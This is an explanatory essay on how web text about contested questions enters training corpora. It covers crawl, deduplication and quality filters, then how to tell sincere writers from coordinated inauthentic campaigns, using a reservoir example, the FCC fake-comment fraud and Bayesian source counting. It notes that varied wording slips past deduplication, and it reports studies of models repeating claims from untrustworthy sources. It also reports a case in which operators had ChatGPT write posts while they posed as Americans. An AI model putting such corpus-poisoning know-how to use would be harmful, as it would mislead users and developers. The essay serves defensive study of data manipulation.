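# Telling sincere disagreement from coordinated manipulation in AI training data

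## How web text on disputed questions becomes training data

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The text a model learns from is its training corpus, which for most models comes mainly from the public web. People argue on the web, so the corpus contains their arguments about vaccines, borders, diets and whether a town should build a bypass. A contested question is one on which informed or affected people sincerely give different answers.

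Much of the text on a contested question comes from people who believe what they write. Some comes from organised campaigns, in which a government, company or political group plants articles or repeats one message until it looks like a widely held view. A developer who wants a model to learn from sincere writers rather than campaigns has to tell the two apart, usually from little more than the words themselves.

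In a hypothetical example, a town disputes whether its reservoir is contaminated, and the web holds 1,000 pages about it. Of these, 900 say the water is safe, and most of the 900 reprint a single press release by the water company. The other 100 say the water is contaminated. A hundred residents may have written those pages separately, or they may have agreed on one letter that each of them posted, or one firm may have invented a hundred residents and written every page itself. The press release may be accurate, or the water may be contaminated even if a firm invented the residents who say so.

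### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point for web training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a free archive of part of the web about once a month. Its crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, fetched 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks of August 2026, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

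No crawler can fetch everything. Ostendorff (2026) explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that Common Crawl prioritizes sites mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when it takes fewer links to reach a site from other sites. The score doesn't measure accuracy, and a regional newspaper that ran the press release will probably score higher than a resident's blog. The score also does little to find the pages that developers later want. In Ostendorff's simulations, visiting sites in order of centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many of those pages as visiting sites at random, depending on the quality filter used.

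A page's design also affects whether its text becomes training data. Common Crawl downloads a page's raw code but does not run the scripts in it, so it misses any text that those scripts load. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in the archive. It also checked article pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, and found them archived without their text because they load it by script. If a resident's blog worked the same way, their posts about the reservoir dispute would be missing too, even though nobody had chosen to exclude them.

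Developers then cut the archive down. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one of the better documented cases. The model's developers began with 104 crawls, extracted the main text from each page's code, and removed documents in stages.

| Stage | What the developers removed | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | – | 252.6 billion |
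| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages whose wording largely matches another's | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that recur across the collection, such as headers and footers | 9.7 billion |
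| Final mix | Mostly pages with low quality scores or on less useful topics | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty was kept. That overstates the loss, since the raw collection counts a page again each time the crawler returned to it. The same caution applies to *CuraWeb* (2026), whose developers reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies. Two identical documents may be one page fetched in two months or one press release on two sites, and the method does not distinguish these cases. So these totals show very little about how much people on the web copy one another.

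Duplicated text makes models worse and more likely to recite passages from memory, as *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) notes. Developers remove copies for these reasons, which are unrelated to manipulation, but the removal has large effects on how a contested question is represented. For *Olmo 3*, the developers kept only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-duplicates. Under that rule, the reprinted press release would be reduced to roughly one page, quite possibly on a site other than the water company's own. If more than 800 of the 900 pages were reprints, the corpus would contain more pages calling the water contaminated than pages calling it safe.

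Deduplication affects the other side of the dispute differently depending on who wrote its pages. If a hundred residents wrote separately, all hundred pages remain. If they all posted the same letter, only one page remains, provided the letter makes up most of each page. If the firm produced the hundred pages and varied the wording, all of them remain. Deduplication therefore removes most copies of an honest petition but keeps a fabricated campaign whose wording was carefully varied.

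The next filter scores quality. Ostendorff's survey of the standard classifiers found that all of them score a page only by its text, ignoring its links and the site it sits on. The *Olmo 3* classifier was trained on examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and examples of bad text, sampled from the ordinary web. A high score therefore means roughly that a page reads like a helpful explanation. Competent public relations writing could score well while a furious post by someone with a sick child scores badly.

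After scoring the pages, the developers reintroduced repetition by feeding the best-scoring ones to the model up to seven times. Several hundred reprints of a press release could thus be reduced to a single page, which the model would then see seven times during training.

Other developers follow much the same steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rule-based cleaning, deduplication and quality scoring on Common Crawl data up to October 2025. *MobileLLM-R2* describes combining several existing collections, three of them derived from Common Crawl. These also had to be deduplicated against each other, which removed 11.6% of the text. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish far less about their data, so it is uncertain how closely they follow these steps.

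### What survives besides the words

Common Crawl's index records some facts about each page. In *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, davanstrien lists the index's useful columns, including the page's address, site, language and fetch time. davanstrien also warns that the number of captures from a site does not measure its popularity.

Web text in training data lacks most of the information an investigator would want. The author's name survives only if it appeared in the text and the extraction software did not remove it along with the menus. If the text came from a social media account, the account's age, other posts and contacts stay with the platform. The data also has no record of the text's readership. The publication date is usually lost too. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared four widely used pipelines and found that none of them extracted such metadata.

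The crawl date is a poor substitute for the posting date because it shows only that a page existed by a certain day. A hundred posts about the reservoir published within one hour would be a reason for suspicion. But if the crawler first reached them all during the same fortnight in August, their crawl dates would not distinguish them from a hundred posts written over several years. Developers who keep the address and crawl date also normally store them in a separate field from the text the model trains on.

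### Training and retrieval

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding text) over the corpus. That sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. For example, if "the reservoir water is" were followed by "safe" nine times in ten, and nothing else in the text helped predict the next word, the best probability for "safe" would be 0.9.

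The training formula has no term for truth, but the earlier text on a page usually helps a model predict what comes next. A page that opens with a company letterhead continues differently from one that opens with a parent's complaint, and a well-trained model can continue either one to match its opening.

Later phases use much less text. *Olmo 3* describes a middle phase on about 100 billion tokens, many of them questions with answers, followed by fine-tuning on sample conversations and feedback about the model's responses. Fine-tuning shapes how a model answers, including whether it hedges or declines. These phases can also separate text further from its origin. For part of the middle phase's data, the Olmo developers had another model rewrite posts and comments from academically oriented parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions, so a user's remark could become the answer marked correct.

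Many chatbots can also search the web when a user asks something and place the resulting pages in the model's input. This process, called retrieval, leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search. A site's owner can allow one and block the other, but if the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

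The difference matters most when a developer wants to remove fabricated material. A developer who discovers that a firm invented the hundred residents can block the firm's sites from search, and the next answer will not draw on them. The developer cannot remove a page from trained weights in the same way, because no identifiable part of the weights corresponds to a particular page. DFRLab says that full retraining is the only fix. That is probably too strong as a claim about behaviour, since further fine-tuning can change what a model says on a topic, though it does not necessarily undo what the page contributed. DFRLab also points out that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not establish that any model trained on it.

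Retrieval also lets a model take the source into account, because the text can come with its web address. Models have not always used this information well. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models invented documents labelled with their supposed sources and told them to disregard untrustworthy ones. When the only relevant document was fan fiction or an unsigned screed, every model repeated its claims more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. Yet the same models could identify the better sources when asked. Those models are now more than a year old, and the ones that reasoned at length before answering already did better than the rest.

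### What "model belief" means

Planted text might change a model belief, which is a model's stable preference for one answer over its rivals, measured by the probabilities it assigns or by its answers across many wordings of a question. If a model answers yes to both "Is the reservoir safe?" and "Is the reservoir contaminated?", its answers show a tendency to agree rather than a model belief about the water.

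Definitions of this sort are common in the field. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that a measurement of belief should give the same result when the question is merely reworded, since otherwise it may be measuring features of the sentence. They also consider coherence alone too weak a test.

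The term "belief" is useful only if models behave consistently enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 1,500 cases, with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the outcomes of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From part of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that the term describes something, but every case had a definite yes-or-no outcome. Many contested questions depend partly on values, and we can only assume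 that models are as consistent on those.

A model's support for an answer can also be strong and still shift easily, so asking about the reservoir only once would not show how stable the answer is. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated how often a model's support for a claim stays above a threshold when the claim appears alongside other statements that the model does not reject. Among claims with equal initial support, the less stable ones shifted more when a user kept challenging them in 83% of the combinations of model and subject tested.

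None of it implies that a model is conscious or has a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word "quasi-belief" to set that question aside. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that this definition only stipulates how to use a word and makes no claim about what belief really is. The term "model belief" is a stipulation of the same kind.

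### Two questions about one corpus

A developer could consult the 1,000 pages to find out whether the water is contaminated or what people in the town think. The pages bear on both questions, but the same page can be strong evidence for one and worthless for the other.

The weight of a claim about the state of the water depends on how the writer came to know it. One resident who sent a sample to a laboratory may be stronger evidence than several hundred reprints, and ninety-nine neighbours who signed a letter without testing anything add little evidence beyond that of the person who drafted it. A page by an invented resident would still be useful if it linked to a genuine laboratory report, because the report would be equally reliable wherever it appeared.

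Those ninety-nine neighbours all count as evidence of opinion in the town, because each holds the view even if someone else worded it. The reprinted press release shows one company's position and gives some indication of what editors were willing to print. The invented residents represent nobody's opinion in the town. People who write web pages are also unrepresentative of any town, so even a corpus with no manipulation would be a rough guide to what residents think.

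A developer can't answer either question from the ratio of 900 to 100, but such ratios affect what a model learns in pretraining. The two questions also require the data to be cleaned differently. Keeping only one copy of the shared letter is reasonable for learning about the water, but it would discard the views of ninety-nine people if the developer wants to learn about the town.

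## What counts as sincere, authentic and coordinated

A developer who wanted to remove the invented residents from the corpus and keep the real ones would first have to say how the two differ. Four properties matter here, and discussions of online manipulation often conflate them.

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it. It is authentic if the speaker does not misrepresent who is speaking, on whose behalf, or how many people are speaking. It is coordinated if the people who produced or spread it worked together, openly or in secret. It is true if it describes the facts correctly.

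Truth, sincerity, coordination and authenticity can each change while the other three stay fixed. Suppose a resident believes the reservoir is contaminated, writes a page saying so under her own name without consulting anybody, and is right. If the water were clean, her page would be false but just as sincere. If she thought the water was fine and only wanted the council to replace the pipes, the page would be true but insincere. If she and her neighbours drafted it together and each posted a copy, it would be coordinated. If she posted it again under ten made-up names, it would be inauthentic, even though she believed it and worked alone.

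An invented resident has no beliefs, so whether the page is sincere depends on its real writer, who may well agree with it. A fabricated campaign can therefore be both sincere and true, and a rule against insincere or false pages would not exclude it.

Authenticity and coordination also come in degrees. The legal scholar douek (2020) argued in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* that deciding what counts as either requires value judgments, and that all kinds of actors will exploit the ambiguity. A blogger who asks five friends to share a post is coordinating a little and making the post look slightly more popular than it otherwise would.

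### How platforms drew the line

Most of the working definitions come from social media companies, which needed grounds for removing accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, traces the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to July 2018. Facebook was then removing accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. That November, *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) defined the behaviour as people or organisations working together to build networks of accounts "to mislead others about who they are, or what they're doing". Read literally, this definition also covers protesters who hide their names from the police.

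Facebook narrowed the definition in October 2019. For domestic, non-government campaigns, the test became whether fake accounts were central to the operation. If they were, Facebook would also remove the authentic accounts directly involved. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) explained that most of what these campaigns post can't be proved false and would be ordinary political speech if real supporters posted it, so the company would act on behaviour, regardless of who the actors were or what they said. By January 2021, the definition in Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) also included the purpose of manipulating public debate for a strategic goal.

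Later that year Facebook began removing networks made up mainly of real people. Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, called these targets "coordinated social harm", meaning organised groups that repeatedly break the platform's rules and cause harm on or off it. The first case was a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions. Its members used real and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, and their posts typically portrayed violence as the way to end the restrictions. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) criticised the removal for having no legal basis beyond Facebook's own rules. Many of these people presumably believed what they posted, so Facebook was removing them mainly for the harm they did rather than for deception.

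Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines coordinated inauthentic behavior as especially sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or seem authentic. Earlier versions of the policy also banned deceiving users about how popular something was. The current version omits that clause, though other Meta rules may cover the same conduct. The clause was arguably the most important one for AI developers, because a model learns from how often a claim appears.

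Other platforms chose different tests, which Mannocci and colleagues compare. Twitter's "information operation" (2018) covered only manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor, so it would not have covered a private firm that invented a hundred residents. Twitter's "coordinated harmful activity" (2021) required joint action and harm but not deception. Reddit's "content manipulation" (2022) includes spam, rigged votes and other artificial promotion, with no mention of coordination. TikTok's "covert influence operations" (2023) require networks of accounts that mislead people or TikTok's systems while trying to sway public discussion.

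None of these definitions depends on whether people believe what they post. Whether the posts are true matters only indirectly, for example through the rule on health misinformation that the Querdenken network broke.

### The survey's framework

Mannocci and colleagues try to organise these definitions by dividing coordinated behaviour into three components. The actors are the people or organisations involved, who may or may not present themselves accurately. The actions are what they do, such as posting or sharing, and are usually all an observer can see. The intent is their goal, which is typically unknown, so investigators have to infer it from the actions.

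Cases differ along four dimensions: authenticity, harmfulness, orchestration and change over time. Authenticity and harmfulness vary separately, according to the survey. A hate group can organise under real names, for example, and dissidents can use false ones. Orchestration is the amount of planning. One operator may control thousands of automated accounts, whereas the small investors who drove up GameStop's share price in January 2021 organised themselves on Reddit without a central authority. Change over time distinguishes a spammer who repeats one action from a state campaign that alters its topics and tactics over years.

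The most useful part of this framework is that it separates authenticity from harm. Harm is a poor test on a contested question because people on each side tend to think the other side's campaign is harmful. The survey acknowledges that the target of a boycott may see it as an attack while its supporters see it as justified activism. A developer who filtered by harm would often have to take a side first.

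The framework has no dimension for sincerity or truth. Intent isn't a substitute for sincerity, since two people can both intend to sway a council when only one of them believes the argument. In the survey, "coordination" also covers viral trends in which people merely imitate what they see. Many of the detection methods it reviews go further and define coordination as unusual similarity or timing, but residents who read the same newspaper article might post similar things on the same evening without having worked together.

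### Seven hard cases

The table applies the properties to cases that the definitions don't fit easily. It has no column for truth because these descriptions don't determine whether a particular claim is true.

| Case | Sincere? | Authentic? | Coordinated? | Grounds for removal as manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers reserve rally seats they won't use | No | Mostly | Yes, openly | Only where one person posed as several |
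| Spamouflage, a pro-Beijing spam network | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protesters post under false names | Yes | Name false, number accurate | Often | No |
| Real supporters send a form letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paid advocate believes the message | Yes | If the payment is disclosed | Usually | Weak, even if the payment is hidden |
| A believer unknowingly repeats a state script | Yes | Yes | No | No, though the operation's own posts qualify |
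| A language model writes a sincere person's post | Yes, if the person agrees with it | Yes | No | No |

In June 2020 opponents of Donald Trump, many of them teenagers, requested free tickets to his rally in Tulsa that they didn't intend to use. The campaign announced more than a million requests, but just under 6,200 people came to the 19,000-seat arena. Mannocci and colleagues attribute the empty seats to the prank. The Los Angeles Times article *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump’s comeback rally?* (2020) judged that unlikely, though the requests may have inflated the campaign's expectations. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated the prank as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the participants didn't use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users. The 2018 wording fits them better, because they worked together to mislead the campaign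 about what they were doing. Some also made their group look larger than it was. A Republican strategist said his daughter and her friends held hundreds of tickets, and the campaign's website accepted temporary phone numbers.

The Spamouflage network attacked the Hong Kong protesters in 2019. In *Spamouflage*, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) found that it used hijacked or fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook and had little impact. Google and Twitter classed it as an influence or information operation, according to Mannocci and colleagues, while Reddit considered the material low-quality and one-sided but found no violation of its rules. The accounts on Reddit may have behaved differently from those elsewhere, so the disagreement only suggests that the platforms' definitions differ. Even so, a developer who used the platforms' verdicts to label training data would end up with inconsistent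 labels.

The survey classes Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities as inauthentic but harmless. Calling them inauthentic seems hasty, because a pseudonym usually withholds a name that readers weren't relying on, and a protester with one pseudonym still counts as one protester. It would be different if the protester posed as a police officer who had witnessed a shooting, because readers would then believe the account partly because of the false identity.

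Payment raises a similar issue. Paid advocates may believe what they post, but hiding the payment misleads readers about whom they speak for. Campaigns also routinely recruit supporters to post, and Wired's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* argues that platforms have not clearly separated coordinated behaviour from ordinary campaigning. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* describes a clearer case, in which the US consultancy Rally Forge used fake accounts to leave thousands of comments for clients that included a pro-hunting group. Even if some of its staff sincerely supported hunting, the comments were deceptive because they were posted under invented identities.

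Influence operations also mix with the sincere opinions they exploit. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and had the model write posts against US data centres. X later announced finding about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, argues that China didn't create the American opposition and that foreign involvement is no excuse for dismissing it. An August survey cited in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) supports this, with 61% of Americans opposing new data centres in their area.

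An American who agreed with one of the operation's posts and repeated it would be sincere and authentic, and would not have coordinated with anyone. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Facebook's finding that real people "unwittingly" post memes that other influence operations created. Even if the American's post matched the operator's word for word, only the operator's would be grounds for removal. That decision depends on who posted the words and how, so a filter that matched wording alone would remove both posts.

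Authorship by a language model is weak evidence of manipulation. A model wrote the posts in this operation, but a model may also draft a complaint for a resident who struggles with written English and who reads the draft, agrees with it and signs it. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, distinguishes comments whose substance came from software from comments attributed to people who never submitted them. It recommends flagging computer-generated comments where feasible. Today, that would also flag the resident's complaint.

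### The net neutrality comments of 2017

ACUS was responding in part to the largest known test of these distinctions. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

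The fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the industry group Broadband for America produced more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in support of the rules. Investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million supporting the rules, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. Slightly more than half of the fake comments therefore opposed repeal, and removing only the industry's fakes would have left more than 9 million in place.

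The two sides fabricated their comments differently. According to the Federalist Society, the Californian student used software to generate false names. The industry's contractors mostly used the names of real people. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of contracts from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and another company to a small advertising firm. The firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments submitted in their names, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from stolen records posted online in 2016 and recycled most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Checking whether the named people existed might have caught the student's comments but not the firm's.

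If those 1.5 million people had seen the advertisements and agreed, the same text under the same names would have been a mass comment campaign. ACUS regards such campaigns as legitimate, and many advocacy groups run them. The decisive difference was consent, which cannot be detected from the wording. One person complained that the contractors had used their name to promote "a viewpoint that I do not hold". Another found a comment in their dead father's name. Even with consent, the campaign would not have been fully authentic, because the investigators found that its organisers had hidden the industry's involvement.

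Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that opposed the repeal, argued in ProMarket (2021) that officials were wrongly grouping genuine form letters with fraud. He was criticising *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report that consultants had prepared for ACUS. Feld argued that even a one-click comment is evidence of how many people care about a policy, and that fabricated comments corrupt that evidence much as false data corrupt a study. ACUS says in its final recommendation that it is not suggesting that agencies should treat the different kinds of comment alike.

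It also suggests that an agency may display one representative copy of a form letter, provided that any total it reports includes the identical ones. A developer could similarly store the number of verified senders with the one copy that survives deduplication. This would record how many people signed without implying that each signature was new evidence about the policy's merits. In a separate statement, Randolph May, a senior fellow of the agency, endorsed a colleague's warning against treating the comment process as a plebiscite.

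### Which combination justifies removal

The case for removing text as manipulation is clearest when people work together to attribute it to speakers who don't exist or who never agreed to it, which deceives readers about who is speaking or how many speakers there are. Such text is coordinated inauthentic content even if its claims are true and the people behind it believe them. The Californian student apparently acted alone, so "coordinated" does not strictly apply, but one person posing as millions deceives readers in the same way and warrants the same treatment.

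The case for removal is weaker when real people hide a sponsor, because naming the sponsor would correct the deception without deleting a view the author may hold.

None of the other properties is enough on its own to justify excluding text. A rule against coordination would exclude every petition. A rule against insincerity, even if developers could detect it, would exclude arguments a lawyer makes for a client without believing them. A rule against falsehood would require developers to settle a contested question before deciding which evidence about it to keep. Developers may have other reasons to exclude text, such as incitement to violence, but those apply whether or not the author is sincere.

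One objection is that deception requires intent, and nobody can read intent from text. Researchers who study these campaigns largely agree that intent is hard to establish. *The Coordination Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) infers it from context, such as a burst of activity around a news event or a call for participants on another site, and warns that this produces many false positives. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) adds that mistaken enforcement can silence activism.

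The objection is weaker against a rule about authenticity than against one about sincerity. To establish that the FCC comments were fake, investigators had to find out whether the named people had agreed to them, but not what everyone in the chain of contracts wanted or knew. The comments were fabricated, even though investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

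But text does not reveal consent either. A developer with only the text of the 1.5 million letters could not have told whether any of the people named had agreed to send one. The investigators also had the campaign's internal documents and could trace names to stolen records. Platforms can see login patterns and device information, though DiResta notes that even these don't always establish who ran a network. Fabricated text may also be harder to recognize than it used to be. Schneier on Security (2021) attributed the discovery of the net neutrality fraud to its crudeness and warned that AI could produce comments that seem genuine.

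## How much evidence repeated claims carry

Even if a developer could confirm that all hundred residents exist and believe what they wrote, their pages might provide almost no evidence about the water. A report supports a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false, and sincere people often repeat things they have not checked.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in response to evidence, makes this exact. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio *L*, the probability of receiving that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. If a resident is twice as likely to complain when the water is contaminated as when it is clean, *L* is 2, and one complaint moves even odds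 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Ten independent complaints of this kind multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%. If nine of the ten residents copied the first resident's complaint, and would have done so whether or not it was right, all ten complaints together multiply the odds by only 2, which raises the probability to 67%. In general, if one report multiplies the odds by *L*, then *n* independent reports multiply them by *L*ⁿ, but one report and any number of pure copies still multiply them by only *L*.

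Two reliable people will often agree simply because both are usually right, so independence here has to allow for that kind of agreement. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students who each get five out of six logic problems right. Their answers are independent if, once we know whether an answer is correct, learning that one student gave it doesn't change the chance that the other did. On its own, one student's answer justifies about 83% confidence. Independent agreement from the other raises that to 25/26, or about 96%, while a copied answer leaves it at 83%.

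Sincerity affects the calculation only indirectly, because lying usually makes people less reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that interests and biases can also make an expert's sincere opinions less accurate. A resident who honestly blames the water for every illness would complain either way, so *L* is close to 1. A company spokesperson who reads out accurate laboratory results without believing them can have a high *L*.

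### Between independence and copying

Most groups of people are neither fully independent nor pure copies of one another. If every pair of reports is equally correlated, the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent reports that would carry as much evidence, is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of reports and *r* is the correlation between any two sources' errors, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. With *r* = 0.1, 100 reports count as about 9. With *r* = 0.5, they count as about 2. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.1 no crowd can count as more than 10, and going from 100 reports to 1,000 adds less than one source.

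The idea goes back at least to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the formula above for experts who each state a probability. It assumes that their log-odds follow a bell curve with the same spread whether the claim is true or false, that all the experts are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. The group's evidence, measured in log-odds, is then on average the effective number times one expert's evidence. So if a typical report multiplies the odds by *L*, the group multiplies them by roughly *L* raised to the effective number.

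Web pages don't satisfy these assumptions. They usually make claims without giving probabilities, and they come in clusters, with strong dependence within a cluster and little between clusters. The formula is still a much better guide than a simple count. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, a method that wrongly assumed independence became much less accurate as the correlation and the number of experts rose.

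How dependence arises also matters. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with a common background, all of which can produce the same correlation. In one example, two fallible friends each predict a storm after seeing a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's raises it to 82% if they saw different forecasts, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

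Even when both friends rely on the same forecast, the second friend's report adds some evidence, because it makes it more likely that the forecast did predict a storm. But however many friends repeat it, the probability of a storm can't rise above 80%, the reliability of the forecast. Similarly, a hundred pages about one laboratory test could establish what the laboratory found without making the laboratory any more likely to be right.

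Pilditch and colleagues also found a limit to this kind of analysis. Suppose a third friend listens to the other two and passes on only a conclusion. The usual Bayesian method doesn't determine how much less that conclusion should count if the first two relied on the same forecast, so the analyst has to supply the number. Readers of a newspaper article saying that "many residents are worried" face the same problem.

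A developer rarely knows *r*, though algorithms that infer copying can help estimate it. A decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is on its own, but nothing about how the sources are related, can take the cautious approach of choosing the strategy that works best under the worst possible correlation. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, proved that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, this approach can rely on a single source and ignore all the others. Someone deciding whether to drink the water would then use the best page and ignore the other 999. This is too cautious if there is any evidence that the pages are partly independent, but it shows that a large number of reports guarantees little by itself.

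### The reservoir pages

Suppose that 850 of the 900 pages calling the water safe reprint the press release, and that a single report on either side has *L* = 2 in favour of its claim. The table gives rough figures for each version of the example.

| Pages | Effective number of sources | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 residents whose errors are unrelated | 100 | × about 10³⁰ for contamination |
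| 100 residents, *r* = 0.1 | 9.2 | × about 580 for contamination |
| 100 residents, *r* = 0.5 | 2.0 | × about 4 for contamination |
| 100 copies of one letter that no other signer checked | 1 | × 2 for contamination |
| 100 pages by a firm that would have written them anyway | 0 | None |
| 850 reprints of a press release that no editor checked | 1 | × 2 for safety |
| 50 other pages calling the water safe, *r* = 0.1 | 8.5 | × about 360 for safety |

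The top row is unrealistic because no town has a hundred residents whose errors are completely unrelated. They read the same local news and may all blame the water for the same stomach bug. Residents who wrote separately are more likely to resemble the rows with *r* = 0.1 or 0.5. If *r* = 0.1 for both sides and the two sides' errors are unrelated to each other, the 900 pages count as about 9.9 sources and the 100 pages as about 9.2, so the nine-to-one majority almost disappears.

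The invented residents count as zero sources, since the firm would have produced their pages whatever the state of the water.

Giving every report the same *L* is also unrealistic. The water company tests its water and so knows more about it than most residents do, but the company has an obvious reason to say the water is safe. If it would always issue the press release when the water was safe, and nine times in ten when it was unsafe, *L* is only about 1.1. If heavy fines made the company twenty times less likely to issue the release when the water was unsafe, *L* would be 20, more than the combined 16 from four independent residents with *L* = 2 each. Reprints change neither figure unless editors check the claim. An editor who prints every accurate release and rejects half of the inaccurate ones doubles *L*.

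### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers have argued about the editor's case in more general terms. Goldman asked whether a layperson facing experts who disagree should side with the larger group, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. For one guru and one follower who hold the same belief, the combined likelihood ratio is the guru's own ratio multiplied by

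P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim false)

A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so this fraction is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 for someone who adopts only 80% of the guru's beliefs, true and false alike, because 0.8/0.8 = 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The same applies to people who pass on a rumour uncritically, so hearing it from four of them is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

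A follower adds evidence when the fraction is above 1, meaning that the follower is more likely to agree with the guru if the guru is right than if the guru is wrong. That can happen if the follower has separate evidence for the belief, such as a second experiment, or listens to the guru's reasons and looks for flaws in them. A smaller group can therefore provide more evidence than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not advise a novice to favour creationism even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

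Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind this argument is true in general and says that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower may have chosen the guru with care, for instance, and that choice is evidence about the guru. Jennifer Lackey took a similar position in 2013. As Barnett explains, Lackey holds that followers add evidence if they assess a source's reliability and watch for contrary evidence, but not if they merely repeat what it says. She attributes the second group's failure to add evidence to their irrationality and sees no need for a principle about dependence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the view with two experts who separately base an opinion on the same new book. Because both apply their own expertise to it, they provide more evidence together than either would alone.

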